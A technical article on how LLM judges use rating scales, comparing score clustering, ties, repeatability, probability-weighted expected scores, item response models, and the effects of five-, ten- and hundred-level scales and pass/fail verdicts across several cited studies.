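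Telling the judge that a fully correct or excellent answer earns the maximum kept scores closer to those on the 0–5 scale, especially where answers are clearly right or wrong. On the scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of maths answers that moved by more than 10 positions from their 0–5 score fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, whose requests are more open-ended, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

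Stronger judges were generally less sensitive to the scale. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, GPT-5.4 moved 12.7% of answers by more than 10 positions and Llama 3.1 70B moved 94.0%. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Qwen3 8B (15.7%) was less sensitive than Qwen3 32B (21.0%).

Judges don't always favor high scores. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), individual human raters used levels 4 and 5 for 25.4% of their ratings on a set of essays, but none of the five judges used those levels for more than 9.3% of its scores on any of the six traits. The judges also used level 1 much more often than the raters did.

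Claude Haiku 4.5 used even fewer levels in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which tested judges on essays from the Thai bar exam. The scale allowed half points, but on the 15 essay answers that human examiners also graded, Haiku gave only 3.5 or 7.5, while one examiner's scores ranged from 4 to 10. Haiku's written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so it had evidently read the essays, but its scores amounted to little more than pass or fail. This clustering isn't visible in Haiku's average score, which was 5.03 over a larger set of 150 gradings.

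### Ties

When a judge gives most answers one of a few scores, many pairs tie. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested twelve open-weight judges on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two responses, one GPT-4 preferred and one it rejected, and the judges scored every response separately without a reference. Some of the strongest judges gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10, which left little room to score better responses higher.

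The table shows how three of the judges ordered the pairs. The last two columns follow from the published agreement rates with and without ties.

| Judge | Levels | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 5 | 40.9% | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 10 | 49.9% | 30.9% | 19.2% |
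| InternLM 2.5 20B | 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM 2.5 20B | 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Judges gave fewer ties with ten levels than with five, but this only helps if they order the previously tied answers correctly. For Llama 3 70B, correct orderings rose by 11 points and wrong ones by 4. For InternLM, both rose by about 17 or 18 points, so the extra levels did no better than breaking the ties at random. Orderings were checked against GPT-4's preferences, not a person's, so some of the "wrong" ones may be right.

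### Scores that change when the judge grades again

Girrbach and colleagues also had each judge score every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The most stable judges gave their most frequent score for a response 70–80% of the time, and the least stable did so 40–50% of the time. The least stable judges were hardly repeatable, since a judge choosing at random among five levels would give its most frequent score in about 38% of ten ratings.

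*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured how much a judge's scores vary when it scores the same answer repeatedly. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored two answers to each of 29 questions from 1 to 10, fifty times per answer, at a temperature of 1. The intraclass correlation between repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which gives a single score a margin of error of about ±1.2. The margin for the difference between two single scores is about ±1.7, so if one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9 in one run each, that is weak evidence that the second answer is better.

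The correlations are low partly because the chosen answers were all good (averages of 9.3 and 9.4) and so differed little in quality. The paper estimates that noise makes up 44.7% of the variance for both judges together, which is hard to reconcile with its correlations, which imply 42% for one judge and 23% for the other.

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. In the paper's pairwise test, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict 13.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2.8% at 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure fell from 13.9% to 7.9%. Small numerical differences in how the provider's computers process each request probably cause the remaining variation. A temperature of 0 stops the second most likely score from appearing, but it doesn't make the judge more certain of its score.

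### The expected score

Instead of picking one token, we can average over all the possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

expected score = Σ s × p(s)

Suppose a judge grades two answers from 1 to 5. It gives answer A a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3, and answer B a 4 with probability 0.7 and a 3 with probability 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most likely score, which is 4 for both, so the answers tie. Sampling one score for each would tie them 49% of the time. The expected scores are 4 × 0.7 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.3 for A and 4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 3.7 for B, which shows that the judge leans toward A.

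*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) was the first published work on LLM judges to use this formula. A few weeks earlier, goodside (2023) had proposed the same remedy in a social media post after noticing that GPT-3.5's scores fell on fixed steps and tied. The method is now routine in some fields. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), for example, uses it with GPT-4o as judge on a scale from 0 to 100.

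The judge usually assigns some probability to tokens that aren't scores, such as a space or the word "The". If 10% goes to those tokens, the plain sum is 10% too low, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each score's probability by the total for all the scores. The calculation also requires each score to be a single token, as goodside pointed out. Some models split 74 into "7" and "4", and in those models the probability of 74 is the probability of "7" multiplied by the probability of "4" after "7".

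*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the expected score (the mean) with the most likely score (the mode). The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested with pointwise and pairwise prompts on RewardBench and MT-Bench. A tie counted as half right. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The table gives pointwise accuracy on a nine-level scale when the judge gave no explanation before its score.

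| Judge | Benchmark | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Most of the gain from using the expected score comes from ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs using the expected score gave the right answer 72% of the time. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate.

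Adding levels to the scale was no substitute for using the judge's probabilities to tell answers apart. When the scale grew from 9 levels to 99, the share of pairs whose most likely scores tied rose from 17% to 20% with GPT-4o and fell from 35% to 24% with Llama. When GPT-4o's expected score (the probability-weighted average) was used instead and rounded to the nearest level, the same change reduced ties from 16% to 3%.

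An average also loses information. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both give an expected score of 3. Wang, Zhang and Choi tried penalizing answers for the probability the judge put on low scores, but this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench only from 88.0% to 88.4%. No method of averaging can correct a judge that puts nearly all its probability on the wrong score.

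### Agreement between scores and direct comparisons

A judge can score answer A higher than answer B but choose B when it compares the two directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce these conflicts in *TrustJudge*. They had the judge score on a 100-point scale, averaged the possible scores weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and converted the result to the original 5-point range. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, scores and direct comparisons conflicted in 23.32% of pairs with ordinary scoring and 14.89% with the new method.

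A G-Eval-style expected score already reached 15.77%, so most of the improvement comes from using the probabilities at all. The definition of a conflict also favors any method that breaks ties, because two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner.

A method can reduce conflicts without making scores more accurate. Wang, Song and colleagues had people verify a correct score for each answer, then checked whether *TrustJudge* or ordinary scoring came closer to it. On the 5-point scale, *TrustJudge* came closer in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge. A result of 50% would mean no difference between the methods.

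Implementing the method's formula as printed would flatten the distribution, because the formula applies the exponential function to values described as probabilities. Answer A's score would fall from 4.3 to about 3.3. Dividing each score's probability by the sum of all the scores' probabilities avoids this.

### Why reasoning first can hide the judge's doubts

If the judge writes an explanation before giving a score, the score depends on that explanation. A judge that has just written "this answer contains a serious error" will put nearly all its probability on a low score, even if it could easily have written a more favorable explanation. The score probabilities therefore don't reflect the uncertainty over which explanation the judge would write.

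Wang, Zhang and Choi found that explanations narrowed the score distribution for every judge and prompt they measured. On their nine-level scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise score distribution on RewardBench was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. Removing the explanation raised the accuracy of expected scores by an average of 6.5 percentage points across the four judges, and the accuracy of most likely scores by 1.4 points.

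The average comes almost entirely from the small judges. For GPT-4o, removing the explanation improved the expected score by only 0.6 points and made the most likely score 1.1 points worse. The experiments also predate current judges, many of which are trained to reason at length before answering and might lose more than GPT-4o did if they had to score at once. The result is therefore not a good reason to switch reasoning off, but it does suggest that the expected score from a single reasoned reply adds little. Averaging the scores from several replies would recover some of the lost uncertainty, because each reply can follow a different line of reasoning.

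### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many commercial services don't show token probabilities, or show them only for the few most likely tokens. The usual substitute is to run the judge several times at a temperature of 1 and average the scores. Liu and colleagues had to do this with GPT-4, and the company Cekura reports that they sampled it 20 times. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also used 20 runs.

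The number of runs needed depends on how close the answers' true average scores are. In the example above, each answer's sampled scores have a standard deviation of 0.46. With ten runs each, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 0.2, which is small compared with the true gap of 0.6. Detecting a gap of 0.1 equally well would take 36 times as many runs.

Averaging several sampled scores doesn't always beat a single greedy score. When Stureborg and colleagues compared the two using GPT-4 and ten samples per summary, averaging raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.339 to 0.397 on a five-level scale but lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389 on a ten-level scale. Sampling adds noise, which may outweigh the benefit of breaking ties when the scale already has more levels. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, raising the temperature steadily worsened results for prompts that asked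 for a score alone, while results for prompts that asked for reasoning improved up to a temperature of about 0.5. A sensible default is therefore one greedy score when the prompt asks only for a score, and an average of several samples when it also asks for reasoning.

With an open-weight judge, researchers can also train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers inside the model just before it writes the score. Girrbach and colleagues found that probes recovered useful information from judges whose token probabilities were a poor guide to quality, such as Qwen3 14B. A probe needs labeled training data and access to the model's internal numbers, which people outside the company don't have for a closed model.

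These methods can give different results for the same judge and prompt, so published scores are hard to interpret without knowing which method produced them. *JudgeMoE* (2026) presents a method for combining judge outputs. Its average rank correlation was 0.263 when it used only written scores, 0.310 with only expected scores and 0.367 with both. The paper recommends that every benchmark report specify the score range, the score extraction rule and whether the scores come from token probabilities.

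### A model of how judges use a scale

The methods so far take the judge's scale as it is. The graded response model, which the psychometrician Fumiko Samejima published in 1969 for educational tests, describes how a rater uses a scale. It assumes that the rater perceives each answer as having some quality θ, and gives it a score of at least k once θ passes a threshold βₖ. Because raters aren't perfectly consistent, the threshold is gradual:

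P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

When θ equals βₖ, the probability is one half. The parameter α, called discrimination, sets how sharply the probability rises around the threshold.

Suppose a judge has α = 2 and thresholds of −2, −1, 0 and 1 for scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5. An answer with a quality of 0.5 gets at least a 4 with probability 0.73 and a 5 with probability 0.27, so it gets exactly a 4 with probability 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46.

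Thresholds can also explain why a judge rarely or never gives some ratings. If the thresholds for 3 and 4 are almost equal, few answers fall between them, so the judge rarely gives a 3. If the thresholds for 2 and 3 are far below the quality of every answer, the judge never gives a 1 or 2.

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) used the model to diagnose seven judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. They tested each judge prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. The model gave each version its own thresholds and discrimination but kept an answer's quality the same across all four, so it could separate the effect of the wording from differences between answers.

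They compared the judges' quality estimates in two phases. They did not compare thresholds, because a judge that only gives scores of 3, 4 and 5 has two thresholds to estimate instead of four.

The first phase is a test of the judge's consistency and requires no human ratings. One measure is how much the spread of quality among answers with the same score varies between prompt versions. Choi and colleagues accept up to 10%. The other measure, marginal reliability, should be at least 0.7. It is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

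No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o did best on text, passing on 6 of 14 criteria, and Qwen3 30B passed on none. On images, every judge failed because its results depended too much on the wording of the prompt, although marginal reliability was at least 0.80 throughout.

The two measures suggest different fixes. Adding detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning usually made judges less sensitive to wording. The variation in GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a dialogue sounded fell from 28% to 1%, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 11% to 47% on the same criterion. Using five rating levels instead of three raised marginal reliability on three dialogue criteria from 0.57–0.87 to at least 0.90, and seven levels brought no consistent gain beyond that. Some of the increase is automatic, because a score on a finer scale gives more information about where the judge places an answer.

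Like high repeatability, passing the first phase doesn't show that a judge is right, because the model infers quality from the judge's own scores.

The second phase therefore compares the judge's quality estimates with estimates from human ratings. It measures the gap in quality between the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers, and how much the two sets of estimates differ in distribution. For nearly every judge and criterion, this gap was wider than for people. Choi and colleagues take this to mean that the judges are less sensitive than people to differences in quality, but a judge that gives extreme scores to only a few unusual answers would also produce a wide gap.

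A more serious weakness of comparing distributions is that it ignores which answer received which score. A judge that ranked all the answers in reverse could have almost the same distribution as the human raters. The ordinary correlations in the same study, which are easier to interpret, were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 for text and close to zero for images. The image judges' high marginal reliability therefore did not show that they agreed with people.

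## Comparing five-point, ten-point and hundred-point scales

Survey researchers have argued over the number of levels on a rating scale since at least 1924, when the psychologist Percival Symonds recommended seven. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate the service at a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person used eleven scales, from two levels up to 101, and 129 of them repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later. The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.86 to 0.89 with two to four levels, 0.94 with eight or nine, and 0.90 with 101. Ratings on scales with five or more levels also matched people's overall verdict slightly better than ratings on shorter scales, but these differences were not statistically significant.

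Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*, recommended four to seven levels because they found little improvement beyond seven. They also warned that offering more levels than a rater can tell apart is likely to add measurement error.

These limits may not apply to an LLM judge. One influential explanation for the human limit is that people can only keep about seven categories apart at once, and a language model need not have that limit. However, LLM judges cluster their scores on a few numbers, so a hundred-point scale may allow many more distinctions than they make.

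### Six judges on three scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students rated 150 items on all three scales, in sessions about a week or more apart to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks: MT-Bench, SummEval (news summaries), TruthfulQA, ToxiGen (possibly offensive text), MoralChoice (decisions in moral dilemmas) and STS-B (pairs of sentences to rate for similarity). Six LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral 7B) rated the same items on the same scales without reasoning first.

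For each item, Li and colleagues averaged the students' scores and the judges' scores separately, then calculated the absolute-agreement ICC between the two sets of averages. The table also gives the average error as a share of the scale's range and the reliability of each group's average.

| Scale | Human–judge ICC | Average error | ICC, human panel | ICC, judge panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% | 0.957 | 0.944 |
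| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% | 0.941 | 0.950 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% | 0.953 | 0.947 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a 0–5 scale gives the best agreement with people and a 0–10 scale the worst. The individual benchmarks follow this pattern, with two exceptions.

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
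| SummEval | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The best scale also depended on the judge. GPT-4o, Qwen3 and DeepSeek agreed best with people on 0–5, Gemini and Mistral did best on 0–100, and Llama did equally well on both scales. The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On 0–5, GPT-4o's ICC with the students was 0.816 and Mistral's was 0.596.

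The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is only 0.013, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. For 150 items, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval around 0.853 at roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes both of the other figures. Because the same items were scored on all three scales, the differences between scales are more certain than the width of this interval implies, but calculating how much more certain would require the scores for each item. Each benchmark has only 25 items, so the intervals for individual benchmarks are very wide. For MT-Bench on 0–10, the interval is about 0.24 to 0.78, so chance could easily explain that exception.

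Li and colleagues repeated the test for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures and described the order of the scales as relatively stable. The 0–5 scale came first or tied for first in six of the eight comparisons, but the 0–10 scale came last in only five. Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale was 0.766, 0.768, 0.704 and 0.784 as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1. This spread is larger than the differences between scales in the main result.

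The best scale can also depend on the measure. Llama did worst on 0–10 by ICC but best by average error, which was 14.0% of the range there and about 15.5% on the other two scales.

The low agreement between humans and judges on the 0–10 scale may have as much to do with the students as with the judges. The students agreed with one another least on that scale, almost entirely because of the six men, whose ICC was 0.836 on 0–10 and 0.904 on 0–5. The six women's ICC barely changed. Disagreement among the students makes their average rating noisier and therefore harder for a judge to match, but noise of this size should lower human–judge agreement by less than 0.01, and it fell by 0.048 from 0–5 to 0–10. Something else must explain most of that drop. Because the students and judges changed scales together, the results don't establish which group's rating habits changed, or whether a developer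 who already has human ratings on one scale should have the judge use another.

### Range or granularity

Li and colleagues let all raters use fractions, to change the numeric range without changing the granularity. Someone rating from 0 to 5 could give a 3.7 and make as many distinctions as someone rating from 0 to 100, so the result also doesn't show that six levels are better than 101.

The judges may not have used decimals consistently. Only the prompts for MT-Bench and SummEval mention them. In the paper's twelve sample cases, the judges gave decimal scores in all four cases from those two benchmarks and whole numbers in all eight from the other four benchmarks. On those other four benchmarks, the granularity probably changed along with the range. On the two where the judges clearly used decimals, the 0–10 scale came first on MT-Bench and last on SummEval. The experiment therefore gives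 little evidence that any one range is better when granularity stays the same.

Each judge's scores also shifted between scales. Li and colleagues measured this on all 5,497 items in the benchmarks, after converting every score to the same range. The average ICC between a judge's scores on the three scales was 0.958 on MoralChoice but 0.740 on MT-Bench, where Llama's was 0.868 and Mistral's was 0.479. Some of this inconsistency would have appeared without any change of scale, because the judges ran at a temperature of 1. No judge graded twice on the same scale, so the experiment can't separate this random variation from the effect of changing the scale.

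Scores from different scales are not interchangeable on open-ended tasks. If one team reports an average of 4 out of 5 and another reports 80 out of 100, their judges may have applied different standards.

### Ten newer judges on four scales

The rating experiment in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* varied the number of levels on the scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity, meaning how rude or offensive they were. Ten people rated each sentiment sentence and fifteen rated each toxicity sentence, all from 1 to 7. Their average rating for each sentence served as the standard. The judges were ten reasoning models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Each model was combined with three prompts and four scales, giving 120 designs for each task.

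Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all the scores to the 1–7 range before comparing them with the human averages. The table gives the mean absolute error in points on that range.

| Scale | Levels | Sentiment | Toxicity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| −3 to 3 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 101 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

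The two finer scales had an average error of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for the two coarser ones. About a third of this gap of roughly 0.11 points comes from the −3 to 3 scale. With 1–7 as the only coarse scale, the coarse error is 0.51 and the gap is between 0.07 and 0.08.

The −3 to 3 scale caused trouble only for toxicity. A 0 on this scale converts to a 4 on the 1–7 scale, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the judges took 0 to mean neutral. A judge that gives a harmless sentence a 0 rates it three points too high. For sentiment, the middle of the scale is neutral, and the −3 to 3 scale did about as well as 1–7. Prompts that explained what each score meant reduced the problem with toxicity.

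This also explains the largest shift in the experiment, where changing only the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by 0.93 points, or 15.5% of the range. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff left out the −3 to 3 scale, changing the scale moved the average toxicity score only slightly, by 0.07 points on average and 0.29 at most. For sentiment, the largest shift was only 0.24 points, even with all four scales included.

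The numeric range seems to have mattered little otherwise. The 0–1 scale with two decimals and the 0–100 scale have the same number of levels, and their errors were almost equal.

### Which model judges best depends on the scale

Small shifts still changed which judge agreed best with people. Across the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, five different models ranked first for sentiment and six for toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first for toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three for sentiment on the seven-level scales but between eighth and tenth on the 0–100 scale.

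The models started close together, with average errors on sentiment between 0.34 and 0.41 points, so a small change could move a model several places. Haiku may also have fallen because its scores tend to cluster. Extra levels help least when a judge clusters its scores, and Haiku gave only two different scores to fifteen essays from the Thai bar exam. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not test this explanation.

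For toxicity, the wording of the prompt mattered more than the number of levels. The shortest prompt gave little more than the task and the scale, while the longest described the scores in detail, set out principles and steps for scoring, and included more examples. The average toxicity error was 0.68 with the shortest prompt and 0.50 with the longest. Part of this improvement came from better results on the −3 to 3 scale, but even without that scale, changing the prompt altered a judge's toxicity error by 0.10 points on average, compared with 0.06 for changing the scale. For sentiment, the longest prompt reduced the error only from 0.39 to 0.36.

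Averaging over several scales also did little to reduce bias. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged one model's toxicity scores on the three ordinary scales, bias fell by only 5%. When they averaged the scores of three different models that used the same prompt and scale, it fell by 19% for toxicity and 28% for sentiment. A model that tends to score too high apparently does so on every scale, so adding another model helps more than adding another scale.

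### How much of the gain is rounding

A finer scale can lower a judge's error even if the judge assesses the answers no better. Suppose a judge can predict the average human rating of every answer exactly but has to output a whole number from 1 to 7. If the average is 4.3, the judge outputs 4 and is wrong by 0.3. The error ranges from 0, when the average is a whole number, to 0.5, when it lies halfway between two. If the averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, the mean error is 0.25 points.

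On a scale from 0 to 100, neighboring levels are only 6/100 = 0.06 points apart after conversion to the 1–7 range. The same judge is then wrong by at most 0.03 points, and by 0.015 on average. In general,

average rounding error = range / (4 × (levels − 1))

where the range is the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top, here 6 points.

By this calculation, a perfect judge's average error would fall by 0.235 points after switching from 1–7 to 0–100. The error of the judges in the experiment fell by only about 0.08, because they also made other errors, which rounding sometimes cancels instead of increasing. We can estimate the combined effect by assuming that a judge's errors before rounding follow a bell curve. On the 0–100 scale, where rounding is negligible, the average error was 0.33 for sentiment and 0.54 for toxicity. The table shows the average errors expected when the judge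 has to round to fewer levels.

| Levels | Perfect judge | Error of 0.33 before rounding | Error of 0.54 before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 101 | 0.015 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

For seven levels, the estimates are 0.41 for sentiment and 0.59 for toxicity. The judges' actual errors on the 1–7 scale were 0.41 and 0.61. Rounding can therefore account for all of the difference in error between the scales for sentiment, and most of it for toxicity. Using 101 levels seems to have reduced the rounding error without making the judges' underlying assessments more accurate.

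The table also suggests that levels beyond ten add little. A judge with an error of 0.33 before rounding would gain 0.13 points by going from five levels to ten, but only another 0.03 by going from ten to 101. A less accurate judge gains less at every step, because its other errors hide the effect of rounding. The small gain beyond ten levels resembles the plateau in the survey research, although the cause may be different.

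A hundred-point scale keeps its advantage unless the judge's scores cluster severely. A judge that uses only multiples of five still has 21 levels, which gives an average rounding error of 0.075 points. But if it uses only 70, 80, 90 and 100, it has just four levels and no score low enough for a poor answer.

### Why the two experiments favor different scales

Li and colleagues found no advantage for the 0–100 scale partly because rounding did little harm to the 0–5 scale, which left little for a finer scale to improve. Their raters could use fractions, and the study compared the students' average with the average of six judges. Even if every judge gave a whole number, the average could fall between whole numbers. For example, if three judges give a 3 and three give a 4, their average is 3.5.

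Stureborg and colleagues' GPT-4 results on news summaries also fit this explanation. Ten levels did better than five with a single greedy score, but the two scales performed about equally well after averaging ten sampled scores, because averaging recovered the detail that the five-level scale lost.

The studies also differ in the scale their human raters used. In Li and colleagues' experiment, people and judges always used the same scale, whereas in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's, people always used 1–7 and the researchers converted the judges' scores to match. This conversion is valid only if a 50 out of 100 means the same as a 4 out of 7. It went badly wrong for the −3 to 3 scale but caused no obvious trouble for the others.

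The size of the rounding effect depends on the human ratings the judge has to match. The average of ten people's ratings can be 4.3, but one person's rating on the same scale is a whole number. If that person gives a sentence a 4 and the judge's assessment is 4.3, rounding removes the error. A finer scale is most useful when the human ratings are also fine-grained, or when the judge has to rank answers of similar quality.

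Neither experiment directly compared whole-number scales of five, ten and a hundred levels. The argument for using about ten levels rather than five is based partly on the calculation above and partly on smaller tests.

### Smaller tests of granularity

The cleanest of these tests kept the range the same and changed only the number of levels. For their benchmark *RPC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 score answers to questions about computer science papers on a scale from 0 to 5, once in whole numbers and once with decimals. They compared the scores with human choices between pairs of answers to 300 questions. Pairwise AUC measures how well the scores predict those choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Spearman correlation compares the judge's ranking of whole systems with the human ranking.

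| Judge | AUC, whole numbers | AUC, decimals | Spearman, whole numbers | Spearman, decimals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.703 | 0.726 | 0.923 | 0.914 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.914 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.709 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.918 |

Allowing decimal scores helped all three judges compare single pairs of answers. Chen and colleagues found that whole-number scores clustered more and missed small differences in quality. The gains in AUC were only about two percentage points, however, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. Decimals did not improve the rankings of systems, and the correlations fell by less than 0.01. A system's score is an average over many answers, so rounding mostly cancels out, and the small drop could come from a few systems trading places.

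A test in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. The benchmark measures whether chatbots misuse what they remember about a user. To choose a scale, the researchers had three judges (DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.5-Air and Grok-4-Fast) grade 30 samples with rubrics of five to ten levels. Exact agreement among the judges was 40.0% with five levels, 33.3% with seven and 13.3% with ten, so the researchers chose five.

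Exact agreement inevitably falls somewhat when a scale has more levels. Three judges who pick levels at random all agree 4% of the time with five levels and 1% with ten, which is a small difference. But judges who see similar quality in an answer are also more likely to choose different levels when the levels are closer together. Suppose two judges would place an answer at 65% and 80% of the range. On a scale from 1 to 5, their scores are 3.6 and 4.2 before rounding, so both give a 4. On a scale from 1 to 10, their scores are 6.85 and 8.2, so one gives a 7 and the other an 8. Judges who are closer than this can still disagree with five levels if a rounding boundary falls between them. For example, 62% and 68% become 3.48 and 3.72, which round to 3 and 4.

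The spread of the judges' scores relative to the range is a fairer comparison, and it changed much less, from 0.073 with five levels to 0.088 with ten. With 30 samples, that difference could easily be chance. Pulipaka and colleagues compared the judges only with one another, so this test doesn't show which number of levels brings a judge's scores closest to people's.

In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score how relevant documents were to search queries, then ranked the documents by score. They tested scales of different lengths on ten public datasets and measured the rankings with NDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first. The average across datasets was 0.558 with three levels, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. The gains were small beyond five levels and absent beyond seven, and the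 largest single gain came from using more than two levels.

Extra levels also reduced the advantage of comparing documents directly. Godfrey and colleagues used four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to compare scoring documents one at a time with two methods in which the model orders a list of documents. With eleven levels, scoring was significantly worse than ordering in only 9 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Earlier studies had mostly compared ordering with yes/no relevance scores, so part of the advantage they found came from the coarse scale. But on two private collections of tax and accounting documents, ordering was always significantly better, usually by a slim margin.

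Touché, a dataset of arguments on controversial questions, went against the trend. GPT-4o's NDCG@10 fell with each increase in the number of levels, from 0.417 with three to 0.400 with five, 0.387 with seven and 0.359 with eleven. The number of levels is probably not the underlying problem, because GPT-4o also did poorly when it ordered the documents directly (0.373). The arguments it rates highly seem to differ from those favored by the people who labeled the dataset. With three levels, many documents tie, which hides some of this disagreement. Each added level lets the judge rank more of them in an order that contradicts the labels.

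## Yes/no verdicts against graded scores

A yes/no verdict is a scale with only two levels, so it should have the weaknesses of coarse scales in their strongest form. Some practitioners still recommend it, including Hamel Husain, a consultant who teaches engineers to test AI products. In the AI Evals FAQ's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), he argues that people who rate answers from 1 to 5 disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins, and often choose a middle score to avoid a hard decision. He says pass/fail labels make them decide what they will accept, and are quicker because nobody has to debate adjacent scores. Husain advises teams to start with binary labels to learn what a bad answer looks like, and considers numeric labels usually unnecessary.

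These arguments mainly concern human raters, whose labels developers then use to check the judge. A language model doesn't lose time deciding between a 3 and a 4, but whoever writes its prompt still has to explain the boundaries between levels, and a five-point scale has four boundaries while pass/fail has one.

The argument for graded scores is that answers can be partly right. If the question is why ice floats, an answer that mentions density but makes a serious error about it earns a 3 out of 5, and an answer that gives no cause earns a 1. Both would get a "no" under a yes/no verdict, so a model that improved from giving no cause to giving a flawed one would get the same result.

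*RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) used both formats on the same answers. Models revised the rules on who may join a clinical trial, and GPT-4o compared each revision with the one the trial had adopted. It scored the match from 0 to 4 and gave a yes/no verdict on whether the revision was acceptable. The table shows four of the fifteen model configurations.

| Model | Acceptable | Average score | Scored 3 or 4 | Scored 4 |
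|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 2.8 | 61.6% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 3.0 | 75.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9% | 2.5 | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 2.7 | 66.5% | 5.8% |

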